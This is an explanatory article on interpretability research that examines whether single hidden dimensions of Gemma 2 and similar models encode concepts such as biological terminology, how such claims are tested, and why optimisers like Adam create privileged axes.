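# Do individual hidden dimensions encode domain concepts such as biological terms, and how is such a finding checked?

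## What would it mean for one dimension to encode a concept?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word or word fragment. Between input and prediction, it represents each fragment as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. A hidden dimension is one fixed position in that list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, disagree about whether a single number in the list can mean anything. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, report that some do. For example, they describe dimension 2106 of Gemma-2-2b-it as responding to biological terminology. Gemma-2-2b-it is a small open model from Google DeepMind, tuned to follow instructions.

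"Dimension 2106 encodes biological terms" can mean that the dimension's average activation is different for biological terms than for other text or, more strongly, that the model uses the dimension to arrive at its answers. These two claims need different evidence.

### From a word to 2,304 numbers

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024). Its tokenizer preserves spaces, so the token for a word in mid-sentence includes the space before it. The word "phosphorylation" (the attachment of a phosphate group to a molecule) has its own entry, but many biological words are split into several tokens. For an exam question that mentions NADH, a molecule that carries electrons in the cell, Roh and colleagues list "NAD" and "H" as separate tokens. They also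 mention "kary", a piece of "eukaryotic". A dimension takes a value on each token, so anyone who makes a claim about biological words has to decide how to treat the ones that are split.

The model next looks the token up in a table with one row of 2,304 numbers per vocabulary entry. That row gives the starting vector, h0. At this point "phosphorylation" has the same vector in an exam, a patent and a poem. Then come 26 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens (in a model of this kind, earlier ones), and the feed-forward block works on each token by itself. Each block computes a fresh list of 2,304 numbers and adds it to the vector, position by position. With a for the attention output and m for the feed-forward output:

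h1 = h0 + a1 + m1

h26 = h0 + (a1 + m1) + (a2 + m2) + … + (a26 + m26)

Gemma 2 also rescales each block's input and output, but it adds the rescaled output directly to the running sum, usually called the residual stream. The final number in position 2106 is therefore the initial number plus 52 contributions to that position. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the position keeps the same meaning, so layer 20 could in principle use it for a different purpose than layer 3.

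Dimension 2106 has many values for a single token. The *Gemma2* documentation for Hugging Face's standard software library describes one vector for the embedding (the starting vector) and one for the output of each layer, which makes 27 for this model. "The activation of dimension 2106 on *phosphorylation*" means one of those values or some average of them. Roh and colleagues average over the layers, so their figure mixes early values, which depend mostly on the token, with later ones, which also depend on the surrounding text through attention. Even the word "the" can have a different vector in a biology question than in a legal contract.

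### Dimensions, neurons, directions and learned features

Researchers have looked for concepts in several kinds of unit, where a unit is anything that yields one number per token. A toy model with two hidden dimensions can show how these kinds differ. Suppose the model represents "enzyme" as (4, 3), "theorem" as (4, −3) and "kitchen" as (−4, 3).

| Unit | "enzyme" | "theorem" | "kitchen" |
|---|---|---|---|
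| Hidden dimension 1 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Hidden dimension 2 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Direction with weights (0.6, 0.8) | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned feature | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Dimension 1 is high on both "enzyme" and "theorem", and dimension 2 is high on both "enzyme" and "kitchen", so neither hidden dimension alone picks out the biological word. The combination 0.6 × (dimension 1) + 0.8 × (dimension 2) does. A weighted combination of dimensions like this is called a *direction*, and a single dimension is a direction with only one nonzero weight.

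A *neuron* sits inside a feed-forward block. The one in the table computes the same weighted sum, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output then goes back into the stream through a second set of weights. If those are 0.5 and 0.5, the neuron adds 1.9 to both dimensions, and "enzyme" moves from (4, 3) to (5.9, 4.9). Every neuron can therefore contribute to every hidden dimension. In Gemma 2, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first goes through a smooth curve, and the neurons far outnumber the hidden dimensions. A configuration file for the 2b model, Hugging Face's *gemma-2-2b / config.json*, gives a hidden size of 2,304 and 9,216 neurons per layer, or about 240,000 neurons in all. Google DeepMind's report lists 18,432 for the feed-forward block, exactly double, apparently because it counts both weighted sums. A printout of the larger 27B model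 in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024) is consistent with that explanation, since it shows two input matrices of width 36,864 where the report lists 73,728.

*Learned features* come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a vector into a long list of values, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each value by a stored direction and adding the results. In the toy case, three stored directions suffice: (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The encoder gives "enzyme" the values (5, 0, 0), and 5 × (0.8, 0.6) restores (4, 3) exactly. Real autoencoders restore their input only approximately. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large set of autoencoders for Gemma 2. Those for the 2B model have between about 16,000 and one million learned features each. They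 call these features "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model supposedly contains. They trained the 2B set on the base model, whereas dimension 2106 comes from the instruction-tuned version, so comparing that dimension with the latents involves two different models.

The toy model can store three concepts in two dimensions because their directions overlap a little or point opposite ways. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called *superposition*, and it causes some interference. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts, as both toy dimensions do, is *polysemantic*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) treats polysemantic neurons as a consequence of superposition, while *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) more cautiously calls superposition a hypothesised cause. The nonlinearity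 acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. In theory, this reason does not apply to hidden dimensions, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that some of them still stand out.

Tests of such units often use three procedures. *Probing* trains a simple classifier (a probe) to predict a label, such as "biological term or not", from activations. *Masking* sets a unit to zero while the model runs. *Steering* changes h to h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets its strength.

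The toy model also shows how the last two can mislead. Masking dimension 1 turns both "enzyme" and "kitchen" into (0, 3), so the model can no longer distinguish them. Adding 6 to dimension 2 of "theorem" turns it into (4, 3), which is the vector for "enzyme". Both interventions change how the model handles biology, even though neither dimension is a biology detector.

### Four claims of rising strength

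The *correlation* claim, the weakest, is that dimension 2106 has a different average value on biology text than on other text. It fails if fresh passages, matched for length and layout, show no difference. This test is easy to pass. Both dimensions of the toy model pass it, since each averages zero over the two non-biological words and is well above zero on "enzyme". A researcher who compares any two kinds of text across 2,304 dimensions should expect to find some dimensions that differ.

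The *selectivity* claim is that the dimension fires on biological terms and on little else, where "fires" means that its activation passes a stated threshold. Gurnee and colleagues test the two parts of this claim with the standard measures of precision and recall. Precision is the share of firings that fall on biological terms, and recall is the share of biological terms on which the dimension fires. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 50 biological terms, and the dimension fires on 60 tokens, 40 of them biological. Precision is 40/60, or 67%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%. A dimension that fired at random would have a precision of about 5%, the base rate of biological terms in that text. A precision of 67% would therefore be a real finding, but a third of the firings would still be on other tokens, which is far more than "little else".

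The claim that a dimension is selective for biological terms is false if the dimension activates on many ordinary words (low precision) or fails to activate on many biological terms (low recall). Gurnee and colleagues interpret low precision with high recall to mean that the unit is polysemantic or that it tracks something broader than the label, perhaps all of science. High precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower, such as the vocabulary of metabolism. A list of the tokens with the highest activations helps assess precision at the top of the activation range, but it is almost useless for recall because it omits every biological term that the dimension missed.

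A dimension could be selective only in exam questions. The *generality* claim is that it behaves the same way in any kind of text, including news reports, recipes, patents, fiction and a paragraph about football that contains one biological word. One text in which "mitochondria" leaves the dimension at its resting level would be enough to refute this, as would a kind of writing, such as computer code, that activates it with no biology present. Nobody can sample every kind of text, so researchers can't establish the claim completely, but they can name the kinds they tried.

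The strongest claim is the *use* claim, that the model relies on the value in dimension 2106 when it processes biology. Testing this requires changing the value. The claim is doubtful if the model then handles biology as well as before, or if it gets worse at biology only as much as it gets worse at history and law. The first result is a little less decisive than it looks, because other parts of a network can make up for a missing one.

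Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why the first three claims cannot add up to the fourth. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has associations on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions on the next, and counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, on the top. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. For example, a researcher who can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request has shown that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If intervening at that layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown a real effect under the conditions tested, but has not shown that this is *the* mechanism. Correlation, selectivity and generality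 are all on the lowest rung, however large the sample.

Philosophers who write about neural networks make a similar distinction. Harding's criteria for representation, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports them, require that the system use the information in a pattern of activations to perform its task. The conditions in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) are information, use, and the possibility of misrepresentation. A case of misrepresentation can also be evidence of use. If dimension 2106 fired on "Krebs" in a sentence about a footballer of that name, and the model then continued as if the text were about cells, the error would be good evidence that the model uses the dimension, since the false signal would explain the false output. *Representation in large language models* disputes that misrepresentation belongs among the criteria,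 but keeps a condition close to use.

A model can also use a dimension to answer biology questions without that dimension being selective for biology, as masking the toy model showed. A study can therefore have strong evidence that a dimension matters for biology questions but weak evidence that it is *about* biology.

### Three readings of "biological terminology"

All four claims depend on the phrase "biological terms", which has at least three meanings. It could refer to the topic of a passage, in which case the dimension responds to text about biology. It could also refer to technical vocabulary, meaning the words a glossary would list, or to particular entities such as molecules, organs and organisms. Each meaning predicts different activations, so a few test cases can distinguish them.

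| Token and setting | Topic of the passage | Technical words | Particular entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ATP" in a paragraph on cell respiration | high | high | high |
| "phosphorylation" in the same paragraph | high | high | low (it names a process) |
| "the" in the same paragraph | high | low | low |
| "homeostasis" in a column on office politics | low | high | low |
| "frog" in a fairy tale | low | low | high |

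The first row is consistent with either reading, and papers tend to print examples of this sort. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with politicians. If a dataset contains only the names of people, labelled as politicians or not, a probe cannot distinguish a unit for politicians from one for political content in general. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, the probe cannot distinguish a unit for politicians from one for people, because few random tokens are people's names. What a test can show therefore depends on its examples *without* the concept. Averaging over a whole passage can also hide the difference, because the mean will be high for a topic marker and may be just as high for a word detector if the passage has enough of the right words.

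Roh and colleagues use more than one of these readings. They call dimension 2106 a detector of "biological terminology" and a "Biological Lexicon", and they also write that it targets specific biological entities. They distinguish it from dimension 334, which they take to be the topic marker, and that counts against the first reading. Their examples do not decide between the other two. "ATP" and "glycerol" fit either one, while "phosphorylation" fits the vocabulary reading better. The ten highest tokens for 2106 on their biology questions also include "energy", "tails" and "solid", which are everyday words that name no biological entity.

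## What is the evidence for a biology dimension in Gemma 2?

Researchers found dimension 2106 by ranking dimensions by the size of their values. A few hidden dimensions in large language models take values many times larger than the rest, and most earlier work either suppressed them as a nuisance or preserved them as a quirk. Roh and colleagues, whose study appeared in the July 2026 ACL proceedings, think these dimensions become large because they specialise in particular subjects. If so, researchers can find specialised dimensions without training a probe or a sparse autoencoder. For biology, they can rank the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b-it by their size on biology text, then check which tokens give the top ones their highest values.

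### Fifty exam questions per subject

The text comes from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including high school biology, formal logic and professional law. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the collection. Roh and colleagues treat each subject as a domain and draw 100 questions from it. They use 50 (the identification set) to find the dimensions and the other 50 (the evaluation set) to measure how well the model answers when they mask or steer those dimensions.

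All the published prompts have the same format. In the biology prompts, the first line introduces multiple-choice questions about high school biology, the second is an instruction to reply with a single letter, and the question, the options and the word "Answer" follow. Every biology prompt therefore contains the word "biology". Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the opening lines also produce the same activations in every prompt on the same subject. For example, dimension 334 has the value 147.3 on "biology" in both the prompt about cellular respiration and the one about lipids. A score for high school biology therefore partly reflects the exam format.

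### The importance score

For each dimension j, Roh and colleagues compute an importance score:

s(j) = (1/L) Σ_l (1/N) Σ_n | (1/T) Σ_t h(l, n, t, j) |

Here h is the activation of dimension j at layer l on token t of prompt n. T is the number of tokens in that prompt, N the number of prompts and L the number of layers. The formula first averages the dimension's values over all the tokens of one prompt at one layer, so positive and negative values cancel. It then takes the absolute value of that average and averages the results over the 50 prompts and 26 layers.

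Take the four-token prompt "The cell makes ATP" at a single layer, with four invented dimensions:

| Toy dimension | "The" | "cell" | "makes" | "ATP" | Token average | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | −15 | 15 |
| C | −20 | 20 | −20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A and C both separate the two biological words from the two ordinary ones, C by the wider margin. But C scores zero because its positive and negative values cancel, and A ranks third, behind B, which has the same value on every word, and D, which responds only to the start of the sentence. The score can rank dimensions this way because it takes biology into account only through the choice of prompts. It also ignores differences in sign between layers, because it takes the absolute value of each layer's token average before averaging across layers.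 If A had a token average of −30 at a second layer, its score for this prompt would be (10 + 30)/2 = 20.

Real dimensions resemble B and D. Dimension 1393 ranks second for biology, yet on the respiration question its values are negative on every token except the marker that opens the text. Dimension 535, which ranks sixth, has a value of 932.1 on that marker and at most 15.2 on any other token. Dimension 334 reaches about 2,044 on the same marker. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B has such extreme values only when the marker is part of the input. The marker isn't among the ten highest tokens for dimension 2106, so a huge positive value there doesn't explain that dimension's rank.

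The biology scores drop quickly. Dimension 334 has the highest score, 115.16, which is about 100 times the average of 1.17 over all dimensions. The fifth score is 16.96, the tenth 10.97, the fiftieth 2.95 and the hundredth 1.88. Roh and colleagues call the top 100 domain-critical dimensions. The hundredth score is less than twice the average, so the cut-off does not mark a visible break between large dimensions and ordinary ones. They defend this choice by reporting that the 100 include, on average, 89% of the ten or so dimensions whose masking reduces the model's accuracy most.

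Dimension 2106 ranks seventh for high school biology, with a score between 10.97 and 16.96. This rank is less informative about biology than it seems, because most of the dimensions that are large on biology questions are large on exam questions in general. Eight of the top ten dimensions for high school biology are also in the top ten for high school mathematics. Only 2106 and 682 are unique to the biology list, and 987 and 1046 take their places on the mathematics list.

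### Biology against mathematics

Roh and colleagues first drew two-dimensional maps of the hidden states for 14 high school subjects, and each subject formed its own cluster. Some separation was to be expected because the first line of each prompt names the subject. In a separate calculation, they then looked for dimensions that distinguish biology from mathematics. They call a dimension active on a question if its value is more than three standard deviations from the mean, and its activation frequency is the percentage of questions on which it is active. For example, a dimension active on 40 of 50 biology questions and 10 of 50 mathematics questions would have frequencies of 80% and 20%.

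The paper looks for gaps of more than 30 percentage points. Its examples are dimensions 682 and 1261, which are active mostly in biology, and 987 and 1046, which are active mostly in mathematics. Dimension 2106 is not among them, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

It is also unclear which mean Roh and colleagues use. They credit the rule to Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025), whose *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* compared dimensions with one another. That paper counted a dimension of a T5 model as an outlier at a given layer if the weight that rescales it was more than three standard deviations from the mean weight of all dimensions at that layer. Roh and colleagues apply the rule to activations. If they also compare each dimension with all the others, one as large as 334 should be active on nearly every question in both subjects and show no gap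 between them. If they compare each dimension with its own usual value, "active" means unusually high or low for that dimension.

On either reading, a dimension can be active by being very negative, and dimension 682 seems to be an example. On the respiration question, its highest value is 93.7, on the opening marker. Its second-highest value is 5.2, its tenth-highest is −3.8, and the remaining tokens are lower still. So dimension 682 distinguishes biology questions from mathematics questions, but not by firing on biological words.

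### What dimension 2106 responds to

The main evidence for dimension 2106 is a list of tokens. For each prompt, Roh and colleagues average a dimension's values on each token across the layers, this time keeping the sign, and list the ten tokens with the highest averages. The table shows some of these tokens for four of the top dimensions, omitting the opening marker and listing repeated tokens once.

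| Dimension (biology rank) | Question on cellular respiration | Question on lipids |
|---|---|---|
| 334 (1) | "The" 325.6, "biology" 147.3, "Energy" 138.8, "Krebs" 138.1 | "The" 325.6, "lipids" 148.3, "biology" 147.3, "school" 131.3 |
| 1068 (4) | "the" 64.8, "is" 62.2, "to" 60.7 | "a" 59.5, "the" 59.5, "of" 57.4 |
| 1570 (5) | "phase" 51.3, "energy" 49.4, "production" 49.3 | "head" 49.2, "close" 48.0, "packed" 47.7 |
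| 2106 (7) | "H" 43.8, "ATP" 43.1, "respiration" 41.3, "energy" 41.2, "phosphorylation" 41.1, "ADP" 40.7, "NAD" 38.4 | "acids" 48.6, "ids" 43.2, "acid" 42.3, "glycerol" 40.9, "fatty" 40.7, "tails" 39.8, "lipids" 38.6 |

The tokens for dimension 2106 differ completely between the two questions but remain mostly biochemical, which led the team to describe it as a lexicon. Dimension 1068, by contrast, peaks on function words such as "the", "is" and "of" whatever the question is about. Dimension 1645 peaks on exam wording, such as "Answer" and "questions".

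Dimension 334, the topic marker, peaks on "biology" and "lipids" in the lipid question, and on "mathematics" and "probability" in a mathematics question. It looks less like a detector from its values than from these word lists, because it is high almost everywhere and somewhat higher on topic words. In the lipid question, its value is 148.3 on "lipids", 120.8 on "the" and 115.7 on "about".

Roh and colleagues don't describe the role of dimension 1570, but its highest tokens overlap with those of 2106. Both dimensions have "energy" among their ten highest tokens on the first question, and "acid", "tails" and "solid" on the second. On mathematics questions, 1570 peaks on words like "integers", "sides" and "triangle", so it seems to respond to content words in any subject. A dimension can therefore have a high value on "acid" without being specific to biology. "Phosphorylation", "glycerol" and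 "ATP" are better evidence for a biology dimension, since they appear on the list for 2106 but not on the one for 1570.

The ten highest values of dimension 2106 are around 40, and the absolute value of its average over tokens is at least 10.97. If the dimension were zero except at peaks of 40, more than a quarter of all tokens would have to be peaks to produce that average. So 2106 is either well above zero on much of an ordinary biology question or strongly negative in places, but the ten highest values don't show which.

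Dimension 1046, the counterpart for mathematics, shows why this matters. Roh and colleagues describe it as a dedicated processor for quantitative information, and its highest tokens are mostly digits and symbols. But on a question about the area of a triangle, its highest value is only 0.4, on the digit "2". The second highest is −0.4, and the tenth is −6.3. The dimension is therefore negative on every other token in the prompt, and it comes closest to zero on the numbers. This pattern is still related to numbers, but "strongly activates" is a poor description of it.

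### The hundred highest tokens

Two questions are a small sample, so Roh and colleagues also collect the 100 tokens with the highest activations for each dimension across a whole subject. They sort these tokens into classes using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model instructed to prefer subject-specific classes over general ones. They leave out special tokens such as the opening marker.

On biology questions, 73% of the 100 tokens for dimension 2106 are in the biology class and 19% are general words. High-scoring examples include "roots", "cell", "mitochondria" and "X chromosome", which cover more of biology than the two sample questions, both about biochemistry. On mathematics questions, general words are the largest class, at 54%.

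The 73% for dimension 2106 looks less special next to dimension 334, for which 84% of the top tokens on biology questions are biological. But 334 also favors subject terms in other fields, which make up 53% of its top tokens in mathematics, 64% in chemistry and 44% in computer science. Dimension 2106 has no comparable preference for mathematical terms on mathematics questions. Dimension 1046 has the opposite profile to 2106. On mathematics questions, 34% of its top tokens are numbers and 19% are variables, while on biology questions the largest class is general words, at 44%.

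This comparison between subjects is the strongest part of the token evidence because it rules out the possibility that dimension 2106 responds to whatever terminology a question contains. The comparison alone doesn't establish a preference for biology, since Roh and colleagues do not report the base rate of biological tokens in the biology questions. They also took the tokens they classified from the identification sets of five high school subjects, so the description of 2106 seems to rest on the same 50 biology questions used to rank it.

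### How much the dimension varies

A list of top tokens from mathematics questions also doesn't show how high the values on those tokens are. Roh and colleagues address this with the variances of three dimensions in three subjects. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, should be large for a detector that is high on some tokens of a text and low on the others.

| Dimension | Mathematics | Biology | Computer science |
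|---|---|---|---|
| 1046 ("math") | 92.03 | 59.70 | 73.47 |
| 2106 ("biology") | 33.50 | 80.48 | 56.06 |
| 1807 ("computer science") | 56.72 | 57.07 | 105.10 |

Each dimension varies most in the subject the team named it after. The contrast is sharpest for dimension 2106, whose variance in biology is 2.4 times its variance in mathematics. Its standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the activations, is about 9.0 in biology and 5.8 in mathematics. Nobody had to decide which words count as biological to calculate these figures, so they are independent evidence for the token lists.

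The last column fits less well with the idea that dimension 2106 detects biology. On computer science questions its variance is 56.06, almost exactly halfway between its values for the other two subjects. Questions about arrays and Python presumably contain very little biology, so something else must be changing the dimension's value there. Variance also doesn't show whether a dimension moves up or down, or on which words. The table covers three dimensions that the team had already singled out, and without the same figures for ordinary dimensions, it is hard to judge whether a ratio of 2.4 between two subjects is unusual.

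### Similar dimensions in other models

The numbering of dimensions is arbitrary in each model, so there is no reason to expect dimension 2106 to relate to biology in other models. But other models might also have a dimension near the top of the ranking that peaks on biological terms. Roh and colleagues looked for one in two larger models.

Gemma-2-9b-it, from the same family, has 3,584 dimensions and 42 layers, according to *Gemma 2*. Two of its ten largest dimensions on biology questions look biological. Dimension 79 (seventh) responds to "lipids", "vaccination", "lymphocytes" and "mutations", and dimension 3033 (eighth) responds to "ATP", "homeostasis" and "metabolism". For 3033, 64% of the top tokens on biology questions are biological, while on mathematics questions 51% are general words and 18% are variables, which is close to the result for 2106. Finding two such dimensions suggests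 that a model can spread a subject's vocabulary over more than one dimension. The result is even clearer for mathematics, where numbers make up 73% of the top tokens for dimension 2685.

The evidence is weaker in Llama-3.1-8b-it, a Meta model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Its dimension 4055 ranks fifth in both biology and mathematics and peaks on the names of the subjects, much like dimension 334 in Gemma 2. The candidate for biology is dimension 3516, which ranks thirteenth and responds to "cell" and "fermentation". Roh and colleagues call it a biology-specific entity detector, but biological tokens make up only 33% of its top 100 activations, though they are the largest class. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the drop from 73% in Gemma 2 to 33% is large. I think Llama has a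 good counterpart to Gemma 2's topic marker but only a doubtful one to its biology dimension.

### What the authors concede

Roh and colleagues acknowledge that representations in language models are polysemantic, and that what a researcher finds depends on how finely he or she defines a feature. They say that finer-grained methods such as sparse autoencoders can offer a complementary view. Their own aim was not to separate features as cleanly as possible. They wanted to know whether patterns that people can interpret exist in the model's own dimensions, and whether such dimensions are useful for controlling it. (In their steering experiments, changing only the top dimensions raised accuracy more on average than changing all of them.)

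Their results for dimension 987 illustrate the problem. In the comparison with biology, they name it as one of two dimensions active in mathematics. In their analysis of chemistry questions, where it ranks eighth, they describe it as specialising in chemical substances, with top tokens such as "sulfuric", "iodine" and "calcium", although only 41% of its top tokens there are chemical. A label that fits a dimension in one subject may therefore not fit it in another, and the published analysis of dimension 2106 by token class covers only biology and mathematics.

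They also concede that steering a small set of dimensions may miss subtle variations that depend on context. The method may also not work well where the boundaries of a domain are unclear, as in creative writing or general summarisation, because the features of different domains overlap. High school biology is an easy case by comparison, especially when the first line of every prompt names the subject.

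## Why might a concept sit on one dimension, or not?

There is a simple mathematical reason not to expect much biological meaning in the individual coordinates that Roh and colleagues examined. A quirk in how researchers train language models does make some of these coordinates special, but a special coordinate doesn't necessarily encode a concept.

### The rotation argument

A block in a transformer reads the residual stream by multiplying the vector h by a matrix of weights, W, and it writes to the stream through a second matrix. Elhage and colleagues explain why this makes the axes arbitrary. Take a trained model and rotate every vector in the stream by the same rotation, R. To compensate, multiply every reading matrix by the reverse rotation, Rᵀ. A block that used to compute Wh now computes

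(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

which is the same result, because the two rotations cancel. Multiply every writing matrix by R as well, and each block's contribution arrives in the rotated coordinates, where it adds up correctly with the rest. The new model makes the same predictions as the old one on every text, but each of its hidden dimensions is a mixture of the old ones.

Suppose a model with two hidden dimensions represents "enzyme" as (5, 0) and "theorem" as (0, 5), and one neuron takes input only from dimension 1. The rotation turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

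| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| "enzyme" | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| "theorem" | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Neuron's reading weights | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Weighted sum on "enzyme" | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted sum on "theorem" | 0 | 0 |

Dimension 1 detects enzymes perfectly in the original model, but in the rotated model the concept is spread across both dimensions, and dimension 2 is high for both words. The neuron receives the same input in both cases, so having the concept on one dimension doesn't make a model more accurate.

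With 2,304 dimensions, a vector in a random direction is spread far more thinly, typically with 1/√2304, or 1/48, of its length along each axis. A concept vector of length 48 in such a direction would change each dimension by about 1, and a researcher who looked only at dimension 2106 would probably miss it.

The argument is not quite exact for Gemma 2. Its normalisation step divides a vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change, but then multiplies each dimension by its own learned scale. The scales on a block's input don't affect the argument, because the reading matrix can absorb them. The scales on a block's output have no matrix after them, so a rotated Gemma 2 would need a full matrix in place of those 2,304 scales.

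### Room for more concepts than dimensions

If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, no choice of axes can give every concept its own. The rotation argument alone doesn't rule out a set of 2,304 axes with one concept on each.

A 2,304-dimensional space can hold far more than 2,304 directions if they need only be nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, and for two random directions its size is typically about 1/48. The chance that its size exceeds a limit c is at most 2·exp(−2304c²/2). For c = 0.2, which allows angles about 12 degrees away from perpendicular, this bound is roughly 2 in 10²⁰, so one could draw about 10 billion random directions before expecting a single pair to exceed the limit. That number falls steeply as c shrinks, to about 400,000 at c = 0.15 and only about 300 at c = 0.1,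 which is fewer than the 2,304 exactly perpendicular axes the space already has.

In practice, the limit is how many concepts are active at once. If 100 other concepts are active at strength 1, their small overlaps with a given direction add up to noise of about √100/48, or 0.2. If 2,304 are active, the noise is about 1, as large as the signal. This is why Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, say that superposition is useful only when each feature is rarely active.

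These figures describe capacity but don't show how much of it Gemma 2 uses. They also don't rule out a biology dimension. One strong concept could lie along axis 2106 while hundreds of others have small components on the same axis, but something would have to cause the strong concept to align with it.

### What the optimiser does to the axes

Elhage and colleagues took up the question because Tim Dettmers had found residual dimensions in large models with values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should be spread over all of them. The team also found dimensions with unusually large values in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 hidden dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions reached an absolute value above 6 somewhere in the test text.

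A count like that depends on the threshold, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme ones. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A list of 2,304 numbers that are all zero except one has a kurtosis of about 2,300. In arbitrary coordinates, the numbers in a token's vector should look like draws from a bell curve. In the trained model the kurtosis was far above 3, and when the team rotated the same vectors at random, it fell to almost exactly 3. The model therefore had a *privileged basis*, a coordinate system whose axes differ from other directions. (A kurtosis of 3 would not have proved the opposite, since the features themselves could follow a bell curve.)

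In a test of what causes the extreme values, replacing the normalisation step with one that has a single scale for all dimensions left them in place and, if anything, made them worse. Rotating the finished model at random hardly changed its prediction error. This is evidence against another theory, that keeping large and small quantities on separate axes helps because computers store numbers with limited precision.

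The most informative experiment put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks during training. In one model all the blocks shared a rotation, and in another every read and write had its own. Both models predicted text about as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution. In the model with a shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in. In the model with separate rotations, only small traces of them remained. So privileged axes emerge when many layers learn in the same coordinate system, and a model can predict text about as well without them.

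The remaining candidate was the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The usual choice, Adam, divides the change to each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients (a gradient gives the direction and size of the suggested change). Suppose the gradient is (5, 0). Adam's first step is then proportional to (1, 0), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) in the rotated coordinates of the toy model. But if Adam runs in the rotated coordinates, the gradient is (3, 4) and the first step is proportional to (1, 1). Adam's movement therefore depends on the axes. Plain gradient descent steps along (5, 0) in the original coordinates and (3, 4) in the rotated ones, which is the same movement.

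Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the cause by ruling out other explanations, but they did not test another optimiser. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested one in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so they used a small model.

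*From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports the same explanation with a different optimiser, OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's running estimates in a rotated coordinate system. This nearly eliminates the outlier values. Together, these experiments are good evidence that Adam is the main cause, although the cleanest one used a model roughly 200 times smaller than Gemma-2-2b-it.

Roh and colleagues' importance scores suggest that Gemma-2-2b-it has privileged axes too. If its axes were arbitrary, the values in the averaged vectors behind those scores would roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest of the 2,304 scores should be no more than about five times the mean. The score of dimension 334 is about 100 times the mean, and that of dimension 2106 is at least nine times the mean, so the simple prediction from the rotation argument fails for this model. Dimension 1068 is also an exception,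 but it peaks on "the" and "of", so being an exception does not by itself show that a dimension encodes a domain concept.

The experiments on Adam explain why some dimensions are large, but much less about what those dimensions encode. Caples and Neuhaus mention only early evidence that learned features line up with the outlier axes, and leave the question for future work. *S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing models, argues that the dominant directions in a model's weights carry meaning but that their extreme magnitudes are mostly a by-product of training. If that is right, an axis's size is a poor guide to whether it carries a concept, even in a model where some axes do.

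### Why neurons have a stronger claim

For neurons, the architecture itself fixes the axes. If a feed-forward block sets negative values to zero, two neurons with inputs (0, 5) output (0, 5). Rotating the inputs as before gives (−4, 3), which the block turns into (0, 3), but rotating the original output would give (−4, 3). The rotation no longer cancels, so rotating the neurons changes the model. Neurons are also less crowded, since Gemma-2-2B has 104 of them for every hidden dimension.

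Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this helps. They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which a model should prefer "have" to "has". For several kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on that preference. They kept the top units and set the rest to their average values to find how few could preserve the model's behaviour.

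Neurons needed about one-hundredth as many units as the outputs of the same feed-forward blocks. Those outputs are expressed in hidden-dimension coordinates, so this comes close to directly comparing the two coordinate systems for the same computation. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly the full effect, and neurons did as well as the learned features of sparse autoencoders. The team hypothesizes that the nonlinearity gives neurons their advantage over block outputs.

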